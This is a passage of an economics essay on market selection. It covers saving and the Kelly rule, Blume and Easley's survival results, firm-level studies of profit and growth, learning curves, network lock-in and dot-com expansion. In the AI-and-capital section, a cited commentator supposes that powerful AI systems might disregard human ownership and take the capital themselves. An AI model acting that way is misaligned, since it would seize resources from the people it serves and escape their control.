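A saver who started with 10 percent of their combined wealth would catch up with the spender in 58 years, and one who started with 1 percent would catch up in 122 years. The spender would need a return of 16 percent to keep up while still consuming half of it.

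Suppose both owners hold shares in a company that has no new projects that return 8 percent, so it pays out all its profit and never grows. The spender consumes half of his dividends, while the saver uses all of hers to buy more shares, in this company or in others. An owner that never consumes can therefore gain an ever larger share of all wealth even if none of its firms is growth-seeking. The company's accounts would be the same whichever of them owned it.

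The saver's success may still change which firms count as growth-seeking. As savers accumulate money, they compete for investments, and the cost of capital tends to fall. If it fell below the 7 percent that tile maker B earns on ordinary sites, B would become a profit maximizer without changing its behavior.

### The Kelly rule

Owners also differ in how well they invest. In 1992, Blume and Easley modeled investors who each follow a rule for how much of their wealth to save and how to divide their savings among assets. They proved that if one investor's rule always gives the highest expected growth in wealth share, that investor eventually owns everything.

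The highest expected return need not bring the fastest growth, as with the safe and risky firms described earlier. In 1956, John Kelly worked out how a gambler who bets repeatedly at favorable odds can maximize the long-run growth of his money. The Kelly rule is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which penalizes large losses heavily. Suppose an owner divides his wealth between the safe firm, which earns 8 percent, and the risky one, which gains 60 percent or loses 40, and restores the same split every year.

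| Share of wealth in the risky firm | Expected return per year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| 100% | 10.0% | −2.0% |

An owner who follows the Kelly rule puts about 9 percent of their wealth in the risky firm. This adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the owner's growth rate, while consuming half of the returns lowers it by about four points. Bad investing can lower growth even more, since an owner who puts everything in the risky firm loses about 2 percent a year in the long run.

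In a real market, the odds change with prices, which depend on what other investors do. Blume and Easley found that the winning rule is to save at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and to divide the savings among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. A rational investor might not follow this rule, for instance because he prefers less risk than the Kelly rule involves. He can then lose everything to investors whose rules are not a sensible way to pursue their own welfare.

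### Patience and accurate forecasts

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates the process with an economy that has two possible states each period. Suppose the states are wet and dry years, and investors can buy one claim that pays $1 in a wet year and another that pays $1 in a dry year. Each investor consumes a fixed fraction of his wealth and divides the rest between the claims according to how likely he thinks each state is. The price of a wet-year claim is then the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities investors assign to a wet year.

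Suppose the true chance of a wet year is 60 percent. One investor knows this, while the other thinks the chance is 50 percent. The first investor's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after a wet year and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after a dry year. Wet years are more common, so the first investor gains on the second by about 2 percent a year in the long run, and the price of the wet-year claim approaches 60 cents.

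This is another case of replicator dynamics. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, shows that, under similar assumptions, an investor's share grows whenever he assigned the event that occurred a probability above the weighted average.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that among equally patient investors, only those with correct forecasts survive, provided that some investors have them. In his model, people trade shares in assets whose output nobody can store. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended the result to complete markets, where investors can trade claims on every possible event. An investor who is sure that half of all years are wet thinks it impossible that 60 percent will be wet over the very long run. He therefore sells his claims to income in that case, and if that happens, he has nothing left.

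If investors also differ in patience, each one's fate depends on a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − forecasting error

An investor with a discount factor of 0.97 values a benefit next year at 97 percent of the same benefit now, and in the example he consumes 3 percent of his wealth a year. The forecasting error measures how far his probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero for the investor who knows the true odds and about 0.02 for the one who thinks they are even. Every investor whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything.

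Patience can therefore make up for bad forecasts. Suppose the mistaken investor has a discount factor of 0.97 and the accurate one 0.94. Their indexes are −0.051 and −0.062, so the mistaken investor ends up with all the wealth. The price of a wet-year claim then settles at 50 cents, although the claim is worth 60. Blume and Easley (2006) point out in *The Market Organism* that such mispricing can last forever.

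Attitudes to risk mattered in the 1992 result but do not appear in the index, because investors now choose how much to save. A cautious investor makes up for a slower-growing portfolio by saving more. The proof also requires the economy's total output to stay within fixed limits, and Blume and Easley warn that the result may fail if output grows too fast.

### When optimists win

Real markets are incomplete, and this can favor investors who are too optimistic. Suppose a share pays $4 a year on average, but optimists expect $6 and bid its price up to $100. Realistic investors know the share returns only 4 percent at that price. If they need 5 percent to make saving worthwhile, they sell shares and spend the money. The optimists think they are earning 6 percent, so they keep saving and own more shares every year, even though dividends keep falling short of $6. With complete markets, the realists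 could bet against the $6 dividend and take the optimists' money.

The realists in this example behave sensibly, since saving at 4 percent is not worth it to them. They lose wealth share because the optimists save more, and the optimists do so only because they are mistaken. Such optimists could also keep funding a growth-seeking firm if they believed that its extra plants would pay off.

Some other evidence that mistaken investors can succeed is weaker. DeLong, Shleifer and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident investors can come to dominate a market. Blume and Easley object that the investors in that model do not affect prices. In a real market, their buying would raise the price of whatever they were overconfident about, and better-informed investors could profit from this.

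### If capital no longer needs labor

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply similar reasoning to advanced AI. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past. Hammers are worth little without hands to use them, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. If machines could do all the work, extra capital would be useful without extra workers. Returns would then stay high, almost all income would go to the owners of capital, and those who saved most would hold a growing share of wealth.

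In Trammell and Patel's account, almost everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, invest closest to the Kelly rule and can best commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. They expect family trusts and slow-spending foundations to do particularly well. American law typically requires foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets each year. At an 8 percent return, such a foundation grows by about 3 percent a year, more slowly than the spender in the example above. But if automation raised returns to 30 percent, the foundation would grow by 25 percent a year and the spender by only 15 percent.

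The essay's scenario goes beyond what Blume and Easley proved, because the economy in it grows rapidly and without limit. The arithmetic of saving still applies, but their result that attitudes to risk do not matter may not hold.

An owner also gains share only by saving more than others do. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labor at some unknown date. Richer households will then control more of the AI labor, so households save to secure a claim on future wages as well as to earn a return. When each household's share of AI labor is proportional to its wealth, one-year interest rates start at about 10 or 16 percent, depending on which forecasts of AI's arrival the households believe, compared with about 3 percent when wealth has no effect on the shares. Because the households are identical,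 they all save more and consume less, and none gains share.

Households in the model initially save around 80 percent of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. He also suspects that most real households do not expect such a change at all. If so, the few who do could gain share by saving more. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes all households are identical.

The model also complicates the definition of a growth-seeking firm. As capital accumulates, its return from production falls while interest rates stay high. A firm that kept investing would appear growth-seeking if judged only by its output, but its owners would want to expand because doing so gave them a larger claim on AI labor.

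### Falling returns

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital can grow without limit only if its return stays high enough forever, however much capital exists. The return must cover depreciation and leave savers the 3 to 5 percent a year that he assumes they need for postponing consumption. A shortage of land or energy could push it below this level, and so could rapid progress in AI, because each new generation of equipment makes the previous one obsolete. Albrecht accepts that owners of capital may receive a larger share of income, perhaps 60 or 70 percent, but thinks a share of 100 percent would require extreme assumptions.

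Falling returns would slow the saver's gains but not necessarily end them. If the return fell from 8 to 2 percent, a saver who started with 10 percent of the wealth would need 223 years instead of 58 to catch up with the spender. Blume and Easley's more patient investors win even in an economy that never grows. Albrecht's minimum return comes from people's impatience to consume, so an owner that never consumes has no such minimum and might keep investing at 1 percent after everyone else had stopped.

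### Taxes, heirs and theft

An annual tax of 4 percent on the saver's wealth but not the spender's would cancel the saver's advantage, because both fortunes would then grow by 4 percent. A flat tax on consumption would not cancel it, because the saver never pays it. The economist Tom Holden prefers a consumption tax because he cares about inequality in consumption, not wealth. Trammell and Patel agree that this tax would not discourage saving, but note that it would still let ownership become completely concentrated.

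They favor a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot escape it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If he puts all new investment in the other country, it will have twice as much of his capital as the first after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but within a year at 100 percent. High returns therefore make savers both richer and harder to tax.

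Another proposal in the essay is to require rich owners to spend a minimum amount, as foundations already must. This would act directly on the difference in saving. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that spending would be hard to define and that the rule could cause enormous waste.

Fortunes also shrink when owners give money away or their heirs spend it. Each time the saver's fortune halves and the spender's does not, the saver loses about 18 years of progress. A family that consumes nothing for three generations can therefore lose most of its lead if one heir spends extravagantly. Owners that do not die avoid this problem, as do trusts that bar heirs from spending the capital.

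Trammell and Patel's argument also depends on secure property. Zvi accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he doubts that governments or powerful AI systems would respect human ownership on such a scale. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would end up with the capital themselves. Theft or confiscation is especially serious for an owner who postpones all consumption. If the state seized both fortunes after 50 years, the spender would already have consumed $6.1 million, while the saver would lose $46.9 million without having consumed anything.

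## What company records show about profit, growth and survival

Friedman's argument that market selection favors profit maximizers requires profitable firms to expand, and the simplest models of retained earnings assume that they do. Economists who checked this against company accounts found only a weak link between how profitable or productive a firm is and how fast it grows relative to its rivals.

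### Profit margins and growth

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, studied manufacturers with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. They measured profitability by the gross operating margin, the share of sales left after a firm has paid for labor, materials and services. They measured growth by the yearly change in sales, adjusted for inflation. They compared firms within narrow industries, such as dairy products or machine tools, so that most were plausible rivals.

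Researchers first sorted the firms in an industry by profitability and found that average growth was about the same in every group. More productive firms had higher margins, so they had more money to expand with, but they did not grow faster than the others.

Some profitable firms may hold back from expanding because, like Birch, they have run out of good projects, and some less profitable firms may be seeking growth. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using company accounts, which do not show managers' aims or the return on the last dollar invested. The margin on sales is also only a rough measure of the return on capital, which makes any link between profit and growth look weaker than it is.

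Bottazzi and colleagues then compared each firm with itself in different years. In nearly every industry, firms grew faster when their margins were higher than usual. They report that profitability accounts for about 5 percent of the variance of growth rates in most industries, though the index they define gives a higher average, 10 percent in Italy and 7 percent in France. All these figures may overstate how much profitability drives growth, because a large order raises sales and margins in the same year if rent and salaries stay the same.

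The link between profit and growth was less regular in averages over four or five years. Italian dairies, drinks makers and makers of domestic appliances grew more slowly in the periods when they earned more.

In the working-paper version of *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (2007), Alex Coad examined whether profit comes before growth, using data on 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. He used a statistical method designed to separate profit's effect on growth from growth's effect on profit. Higher past profit led to faster growth in sales and employment, but to slower growth in value added, which is the sum of wages and profit. The slower growth in value added may be partly arithmetic, because an exceptionally profitable year raises the base from which the next year's growth is measured. Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that Coad found no robust link between profit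 and later growth.

Coad also found a strong effect of growth on profit. A large, profitable firm may therefore be profitable because it expanded earlier, and a single year's accounts would not show this.

### Productivity levels and productivity gains

Productivity is another possible sign of a better firm. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested it instead of profit, measuring it as value added per employee. The data covered 36,144 manufacturers, again with at least 20 employees, in four countries from 2000 to 2007 (from 2001 in Germany). The American firms were all listed on a stock exchange. The percentages in the table are for the median industry.

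| | France | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,371 | 7,296 | 10,428 | 3,049 |
| Variance of yearly growth that productivity explains | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| The same for averages over several years | about 10% | about 15% | about 10% | about 15% |
| Share of the industry's productivity growth that comes from firms' changing shares of employment | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |

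The last row measures how much selection contributes to efficiency. An industry becomes more productive if its firms improve, or if the more productive firms gain a larger share of its workers. Almost all the improvement came from within firms. In Germany, workers on balance shifted slightly towards less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, although people usually consider their markets more competitive.

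Dosi and colleagues then separated a firm's level of productivity from changes in it. The changes accounted for nearly all of the 14 to 19 percent of yearly variance in growth that productivity explained, and the level for almost none. By their typical estimates, a firm that becomes 10 percent more productive relative to its industry gains about 2 extra percentage points of sales growth that year. If it stays at the new level, its growth then returns to normal. Under replicator dynamics, the advantage would bring extra growth every year for as long as it lasted.

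They suggest that an industry consists of several separate markets. A small Fiat does not compete with a Ferrari, so comparing the two companies' productivity doesn't help much to predict which will gain customers. But if Fiat becomes more productive, it can take sales from other makers of small cars. This is plausible, but testing it would require data on individual products.

A busy year could also produce the same pattern. If orders rise before a firm hires more staff, its sales and its value added per employee both go up, even if the firm is no better than before. Dosi and colleagues found that past growth did not lead to higher productivity, but their test does not rule out effects within the same year. They acknowledge that factors they left out probably make the link look stronger than it is.

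Firm size had a modest effect. In Britain and the United States, productivity explained more of the growth among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger ones. Size made little difference in France, and in Germany the results varied greatly between industries.

### Efficient producers and expensive products

Value added per employee depends on prices as well as on efficiency. Suppose one tile plant makes 110,000 tiles per worker and sells them at 90 cents, while another makes 90,000 and sells them at $1.15. The first brings in $99,000 per worker and the second $103,500. The second plant looks more productive in company accounts, although it makes fewer tiles per worker.

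Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries in which they could observe each producer's quantities and prices separately. Producers with higher physical productivity (output per unit of input) tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier studies of survival measured productivity by revenue, so they mixed the effects of efficiency and demand. Because these effects work in opposite directions, those studies underestimated both.

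Efficiency matters more for survival than it had seemed to, which supports part of Friedman's argument. But strong demand can also keep a less efficient producer profitable enough to stay in business, so a market that selects for profit does not necessarily select for the lowest cost.

Foster and colleagues also found that young producers charge less than established ones. A firm that cuts prices to expand will look unproductive in revenue data even if its factory is very efficient. A profit maximizer may also accept a lower price at first to win customers who will stay, so low prices don't show that a firm is growth-seeking. With either kind of firm, revenue data would understate the link between efficiency and growth.

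### How long an advantage lasts

A trait that explains only a small share of the variation in firms' growth can still matter for selection. In the French data of Dosi and colleagues, the standard deviation of yearly growth within an industry is about 20 percentage points. If a trait explains 1 percent of the variance, firms one standard deviation above average in that trait grow about 2 points faster than average each year. A gap of that size was enough for the better firm to win the 120-year race described earlier.

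But that can happen only if the advantage lasts. Bottazzi and colleagues estimated how much of a firm's position in one year carries over to the next. The average was 94 percent in Italy and 97 percent in France for profit margins, but only 19 and 17 percent for growth. A firm with high margins this year will very probably have them next year, but a fast-growing firm may well not grow fast again.

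Even if 94 percent of a gap in profitability remains after each year, the gap closes too fast for the better firm to take over. At that rate of decline, 6 percent a year, half the gap is gone after 11 years. At 3 percent a year, half is gone after 23. The table applies these rates to the same competition, in which the better firm starts with 10 percent of the capital.

| The 2-point gap in returns | Better firm's eventual share |
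|---|---|
| Never shrinks | Almost 100% |
| Shrinks by 3 percent a year | 17% |
| Shrinks by 6 percent a year | 13% |

This assumes the gap eventually disappears, but a firm might have a permanent advantage, with temporary ups and downs around it. Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2022) tested for such differences in *Survival and the Ergodicity of Corporate Profitability*. They argue that profitability is ergodic among surviving corporations, meaning that over a long enough period each firm's profits follow the same pattern as those of the whole group. They could not reject the hypothesis that all survivors are equally profitable on average.

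If so, no surviving firm keeps the permanent lead that the simplest selection models require. But the test could have missed a real difference, because a gap of 2 points is hard to detect when profits swing widely. The result also applies only to survivors. If the least profitable corporations have closed, selection partly explains why the remaining firms are similar.

*Gibrat's Law Redux* (2016) found that a single random process could describe the profit rates of surviving corporations of every size and industry, but not their growth rates. Firms may therefore have lasting differences in how they expand, but the finding does not show that managers' aims cause them.

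The regressions of Bottazzi and colleagues give a similar result. They include a constant for each firm, which captures any influence on growth that stays the same over the years. In most industries, these constants explain more of the variance in growth than profitability does. A firm's lasting preference for size would be part of its constant, but so would a good location, a valuable patent or a growing niche. Luck would also affect the constants, because each is estimated from at most 15 yearly growth rates.

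### Profit first or growth first

Management researchers have come closer to comparing the two objectives directly. In *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009) followed firms in two large data sets, from Australia and Sweden, to learn how firms come to combine high growth with high profitability. Firms that started with high profitability and low growth did better in later periods than those that grew without first becoming highly profitable.

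*Questioning the Growth Dogma* (Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin, 2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with a sample covering close to 40 percent of all small and medium firms in the European Union. The study confirmed the original result and found that it held over a longer period. A firm's starting position continued to affect its later performance.

The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to two countries. It is harder to tell whether growing too early did any harm, because profitability lasts much longer than growth. A profitable, slow-growing firm can become high on both measures with one good year of sales, while a fast-growing firm with low margins usually needs many years to raise them.

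A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all firms count as highly profitable, half count as fast-growing, and profitability and growth are unrelated. Suppose also that both are normally distributed and persist from year to year as much as they did in Italy.

| Starting position | Chance of being high on both after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| High profit, low growth | 39% | 40% |
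| Low profit, high growth | 6% | 9% |

In this example, profit-first firms do far better even though growth never harms profit and profit never pays for growth. The results of the actual studies may have other causes as well. But such a gap, even one that lasts for years, is not in itself evidence that pursuing growth early damages a firm.

The starting groups also do not match the two objectives. A young firm with low profits may be building a factory that will be very profitable later, and a profitable firm may hardly grow because its owner does not want the extra work.

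A firm can also take over a market without performing well on both measures. Tile maker B outgrows A without ever becoming as profitable, so by the standard of these studies it would count as a disappointment while it was taking over the industry. The studies are a stronger challenge to this example if profitable firms later grow faster, as the results suggest many do. Those firms then resemble the third tile maker, which displaced both A and B. B beat A only because A never increased its reinvestment in a century, and the firms in these studies evidently do not stay in one position that long.

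### Firms that disappear from the data

Competition may select firms more by closing some than by changing how fast the rest grow. Bottazzi and colleagues cite research showing that around half of new firms close within five years. Their own data did not let them measure the effect of entry and exit, and they excluded French firms that had merged or otherwise restructured. Dosi and colleagues could not tell whether a firm had closed or had only stopped reporting its figures.

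These gaps can reverse the result of a comparison between cautious and expansionist firms. Suppose 100 firms of each type start the year at the same size, and a firm that closes loses all its capital.

| | Cautious firms | Expansionist firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that close during the year | 2 | 10 |
| Growth of each surviving firm | 5% | 12% |
| Growth of the whole group's capital | 2.9% | 0.8% |

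The cautious firms are gaining share, but a researcher who saw only the survivors would conclude that the expansionist firms were ahead by seven percentage points a year. The researcher would reach the right conclusion if both groups closed at the same rate.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. A firm that sells itself to a competitor at a good price disappears from the data just as a bankrupt one does, although its plants keep running and its owners have done well. If growth-seeking firms often expand by buying others, leaving out mergers also hides part of their growth. To compare the two types, a researcher would have to trace the capital of every firm that disappeared to find out whether it was lost, sold or still in use under another name.

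## Markets in which early size lowers cost or attracts customers

Company records show no general reward for growing first. But in some markets, size itself makes a firm more competitive, so a firm that expands early may stay ahead even if it is no better managed than its rivals. These increasing returns have three common sources.

Scale economies lower a firm's unit cost as its current output rises. A program that costs $10 million a year to maintain costs $10 per customer with a million customers and $100 with 100,000. Learning by doing lowers unit cost as cumulative output rises, because workers and engineers find better methods with practice. Network effects make a product, such as a telephone, more valuable to each customer as more people use it.

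Economies of scale, learning from experience and network effects differ in how well they protect an early leader. A late rival with enough money can build a plant as large as the leader's, but it cannot easily buy years of practice. A rival telephone network is useless to its first customer, however good the telephones are. Firms in this section foresee the advantages of size and can cut their prices to gain them sooner, whereas neither tile maker planned for its costs to fall with size or growth.

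### When selling below cost pays

Suppose a firm makes battery packs, and each doubling of its cumulative output cuts its unit cost by 20 percent. It has made 1,000 packs so far, and the latest cost $100. Its unit cost is then:

unit cost = $100 × (packs made so far ÷ 1,000)^−0.322

The exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 0.8. The firm plans to make 3,000 packs a year for five years.

| Packs made so far | Unit cost | Time from now |
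|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | |
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 months |
| 4,000 | $64 | 1 year |
| 8,000 | $51 | 2 years 4 months |
| 16,000 | $41 | 5 years |

A customer now offers $60 for one extra pack, which costs $100 to make. Filling the order moves the firm slightly further along the curve, which makes every later pack a little cheaper. Over the five years the firm makes 15,001 packs instead of 15,000, and its total costs rise only by the cost of the last one, $41, so it gains $19 from the order.

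At a 10 percent cost of capital, the savings on later packs have a present value of about $53, so the firm should accept any price above $47. At 30 percent, the lowest acceptable price rises to $54.

*The Learning Curve and Competition* (Spence, 1981) models rival firms with learning curves, including cases where one firm's experience also helps its rivals. Suppose rivals learn as much from each pack as the firm that makes it, and competition forces firms to pass all the savings on to customers. The firm then gains nothing from its experience, so the lowest price it will accept is $100 again.

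Future sales must also be reasonably certain. *The Learning Curve and Optimal Production Under Uncertainty* (1989) analyzes a firm that cannot predict its product's price and can stop producing when the price is too low. Over the relevant range of prices, uncertainty makes experience less valuable, so the firm needs a higher price before it starts to produce.

### Patience or a taste for size

The firm that sells a $100 pack for $60 is maximizing profit, even though it looks growth-seeking. A growth-seeking firm would also accept orders at $40, losing about $7 on each even after counting all the later savings. It would end up with a lower unit cost than the profit maximizer, but less money. Increasing returns therefore give firms a reason to expand early, but do not by themselves favor firms that want size for its own sake.

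A bias towards growth can raise profits if a firm's manager is otherwise short-sighted. Suppose a manager counts only the savings of the next twelve months because she expects to change jobs after that. She refuses any order below about $65 a pack, although the owners would gain from every order above $47. A bonus of $18 per pack would correct her mistake exactly. Among firms run by such managers, those with some bias towards growth would therefore earn more than those without it. But the right bonus depends on how much the firm still has to learn. If it had nothing more to learn, the same bonus would lead the manager to sell packs at $18 below cost.

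Seeking growth can also help a firm outlast its rivals. Suppose two firms are in a market that has room for only one. Each loses $20 million a year until one leaves, and the market is then worth $100 million to the firm that remains. A profit maximizer stays only if its rival has at least a one-in-five chance of leaving within the year, because a smaller chance of winning $100 million wouldn't cover the $20 million loss. If both firms leave at that rate, their combined losses equal the $100 million prize on average. But if one firm's managers will never give up the market, and the rival knows it, the rival does best to leave at once, and the first firm gets the $100 million without taking those losses.

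This advantage is the same as that of a visible commitment to output, except that the rival gives up the whole market instead of part of it. It works only while growth-seeking firms are rare, because when two of them compete, both lose $20 million a year until one runs out of money.

### How a chance lead becomes permanent

With network effects, a firm may win a market through luck. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how this can happen even if every customer chooses sensibly. He had already set out the model in detail in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

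Two products compete for customers who arrive one at a time, and each customer chooses once and for good. There are two types of customer, in equal numbers, and nobody can predict which type will arrive next. The value of a product to a customer is:

value = basic value + gain per existing user × number of existing users

Suppose students and office workers are choosing between two messaging apps, Red and Blue. Each existing user of an app adds $1 to its value. The apps' basic values are as follows.

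| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Student | $10.00 | $5.50 |
| Office worker | $5.50 | $15.00 |

Blue is the better app overall, with an average basic value of $10.25 against Red's $7.75. At first, students choose Red and office workers choose Blue, so Red's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like the winnings of someone betting on coin tosses. If several students happen to arrive in a row, Red pulls ahead.

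Once Red has ten more users than Blue, its extra users are worth $10 to an office worker, which outweighs Blue's $9.50 advantage. From then on, everyone chooses Red and its lead only grows. Similarly, students switch to Blue once it has five more users than Red. One of these two things is certain to happen eventually, after 50 arrivals on average. The chance that Red wins is given by the old problem of the gambler's ruin, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* notes:

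chance that Red wins = lead Blue needs ÷ (lead Blue needs + lead Red needs) = 5 ÷ 15

So the worse app wins the market one time in three. Improving Blue would raise its chances but not guarantee a win. For example, if students preferred Red by only 50 cents, Blue would need a lead of just one user, but Red would still win one time in eleven.

Small subsidies can't undo the result. When Red first leads by ten, a discount of just over 50 cents would win an office worker back to Blue, but after another hundred people have joined Red, the discount would have to be more than $100.

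The result depends on how an app's appeal changes as it grows. If each new user made an app less attractive, for instance by slowing it down, the two apps would each tend towards half of the market. Arthur also points out that the two may share the market indefinitely if the benefits of size level off, as they may for a messaging app whose users care only about reaching twenty friends.

### Buying the lead

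The products in Arthur's model have no owners to set their prices. An owner would have a reason to pay for early customers. Blue's maker could offer each arriving student a discount just large enough to win them. The first student would need a little over $4.50, the next $3.50, and so on as Blue's lead grows. After five arrivals, Blue would have the market. The discounts would cost $12.50 if all five were students, and $6.25 on average, since office workers choose Blue without one. Red's maker could do the same with office workers, but it would need ten customers in a row and would pay $25 on average.

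If owning the whole market is later worth $30, Blue's maker should pay for the discounts, because raising its chance of winning from two-thirds to certainty is worth $10. Red's maker would gain $20 from being certain to win, but the discounts needed would cost more than that. When both makers maximize profit, the better product therefore has an advantage that is missing from Arthur's model.

A growth-seeking owner of Red might pay the $25 anyway, and would win the market unless Blue's maker responded. The worse app would then have won because its owner valued size, rather than by luck. It could also win if Red's maker had more cash, or if Blue's maker thought only about this year's profit.

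### Building for a boom that ends

The models so far assume that firms know how large the market will be. In *Getting Big Too Fast*, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007) simulated two firms that have to guess its size. The firms sell a new product, roughly like a camcorder, and their unit cost falls by 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. Customers hear about the product from each other, so sales grow quickly, peak when most interested households have one, and then fall until they consist only of replacements.

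Each firm follows one of two strategies. An aggressive firm aims for at least 80 percent of the market, cuts its price to get it, and builds even more if it thinks its rival is building too little. A conservative firm aims for half and settles for less if it fears overcapacity. Sterman and colleagues first let firms adjust capacity instantly. They then made adjustment take a year on average and had firms forecast demand by assuming recent growth would continue. The table gives the present value of each firm's profits over 40 years, in billions of dollars. Demand peaks after about 20 years in the slow market and about six in the fast one.

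| Market | Both conservative | Aggressive firm against conservative firm | Both aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, instant capacity | 3.8 each | 5.1 against 2.1 | 3.2 each |
| Fast, instant capacity | 7.6 each | 9.4 against 4.8 | 6.5 each |
| Slow, delayed capacity | 3.5 each | 4.8 against 0.9 | −7.0 each |
| Medium, delayed capacity | 4.4 each | 5.2 against 1.0 | −11.1 each |
| Fast, delayed capacity | 1.9 each | −1.7 against 0.2 | −19.7 each |

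When firms can add capacity instantly, the aggressive strategy is better whatever the rival does, and faster market growth increases the reward. When capacity takes time to build, aggression loses money in the fast-growing market even against a rival that gives way. The aggressive firm still gains the cost advantage it sought, with a unit cost 57 percent below its rival's. But it is still expanding when sales peak, and it then uses less than half of its capacity while paying for all of it.

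In the slow market with delays, the payoffs that Sterman and colleagues report are closer to a game of chicken, in which each firm wants the other to give way, than to the prisoner's dilemma they describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm would do better by being aggressive whatever the other did. But against an aggressive rival, a conservative firm earns 0.9 and an aggressive one loses 7.0, so the better reply is to be conservative. A firm that could convince its rival that it would stay aggressive would earn 4.8.

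If many such pairs of firms meet at random and the strategy that earns more spreads, aggressive firms take over completely when capacity is instant. With delays, they stop spreading at about 14 percent of firms in the slow market and 6 percent in the medium one, because beyond that point they meet each other too often. In the fast market, they disappear.

Aggression is safer when firms can build capacity faster. If they can adjust capacity in six months instead of a year, aggression pays in markets that grow considerably faster. Better information about orders and rivals' plans also helps. Sterman and colleagues write that a steeper learning curve makes aggression riskier, because quickly falling prices speed up the boom. But the results in their accepted draft show the opposite. When each doubling of cumulative output halves the cost, aggression still pays in markets that grow too fast for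 it to pay under a less steep curve.

The simulation leaves out some things that would help an aggressive firm, such as using spare capacity for a new product, but it also leaves out bankruptcy, which would hurt such a firm. The losses depend heavily on poor forecasts, since a firm that saw the peak coming would stop building in time. Sterman and colleagues defend the assumption of poor forecasts with an earlier experiment, in which people managing a product through a similar boom kept missing the peak and building too much, even after a lot of practice. A conservative firm may also profit from an aggressive rival's mistake by buying the rival's plants cheaply after the crash.

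JDS Uniphase, a maker of fiber-optic equipment, expanded as fast as it could in the late 1990s, but orders still piled up faster than it could fill them. When demand collapsed, it cut more than 23,000 jobs, 81 percent of its workforce, and its share price fell by 99 percent. It lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003. Its sales never reached $1 billion in a quarter, so most of that loss must have been write-downs of companies it had bought, not the cost of idle factories.

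### Internet firms in a hurry

Many internet companies tried to exploit increasing returns in the late 1990s under the slogan "get big fast." *Limits to Growth in the New Economy* (Oliva, Sterman and Giese, 2003) describes how they set low prices and advertised heavily because they believed that early, large firms would have a lasting advantage.

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) covers companies that sent business plans to a single venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002, and follows them until 2004. The sample includes companies that never received any money, not just famous successes and failures. Close to half of the companies survived for five years, a lower share than the two-thirds typical of new manufacturers but at least as high as in other young industries.

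Companies that raised money from venture capitalists or other private investors were no more likely to survive than the rest, and the amount they raised made no difference. This is surprising because investors try to choose the best companies and then advise them, and cash helps any firm through a bad year. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the strategy the money paid for did enough harm to cancel these benefits.

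That explanation is plausible, but survival is an incomplete test of a strategy. A venture capitalist may accept many failures for one enormous success, so a strategy could earn a high average return without improving a firm's chance of surviving. Goldfarb and colleagues found no evidence that private investors made a positive return. However, they cite a study of more than 435 venture-backed companies in which $1 invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of the gain came from a handful of investments made by 1997.

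The companies that got furthest with outside funding did worse. In *Patents And The Survival Of Internet Related Ipos*, Cockburn and Wagner (2007) followed 356 internet companies that went public at the height of the boom. By March 2005, nearly two-thirds had left the NASDAQ, though other companies had probably bought some of them.

The online grocer Webvan, which tried to be first in its market and went bankrupt in 2001, fits the argument against haste. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts it with FreshDirect, which stayed in New York and spent its early years improving how it prepared and delivered food. One pair of grocers proves little, especially since grocery delivery has weak network effects, meaning that a customer gains hardly anything when someone in another city orders from the same shop.

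Goldfarb and colleagues argue that the strategy became popular through imitation. Venture capitalists could see what others invested in, but not what the others knew. After a few large investments in a row, each investor had reason to ignore his own doubts and follow. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever had been profitable, but these investors copied each other before anyone knew whether the strategy was profitable. A preference for size can therefore spread through an industry before competition has tested it. According to the study, entrepreneurs who believed that only a huge company could succeed may also never have started smaller ones that would have succeeded.

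### Disputed examples of lock-in

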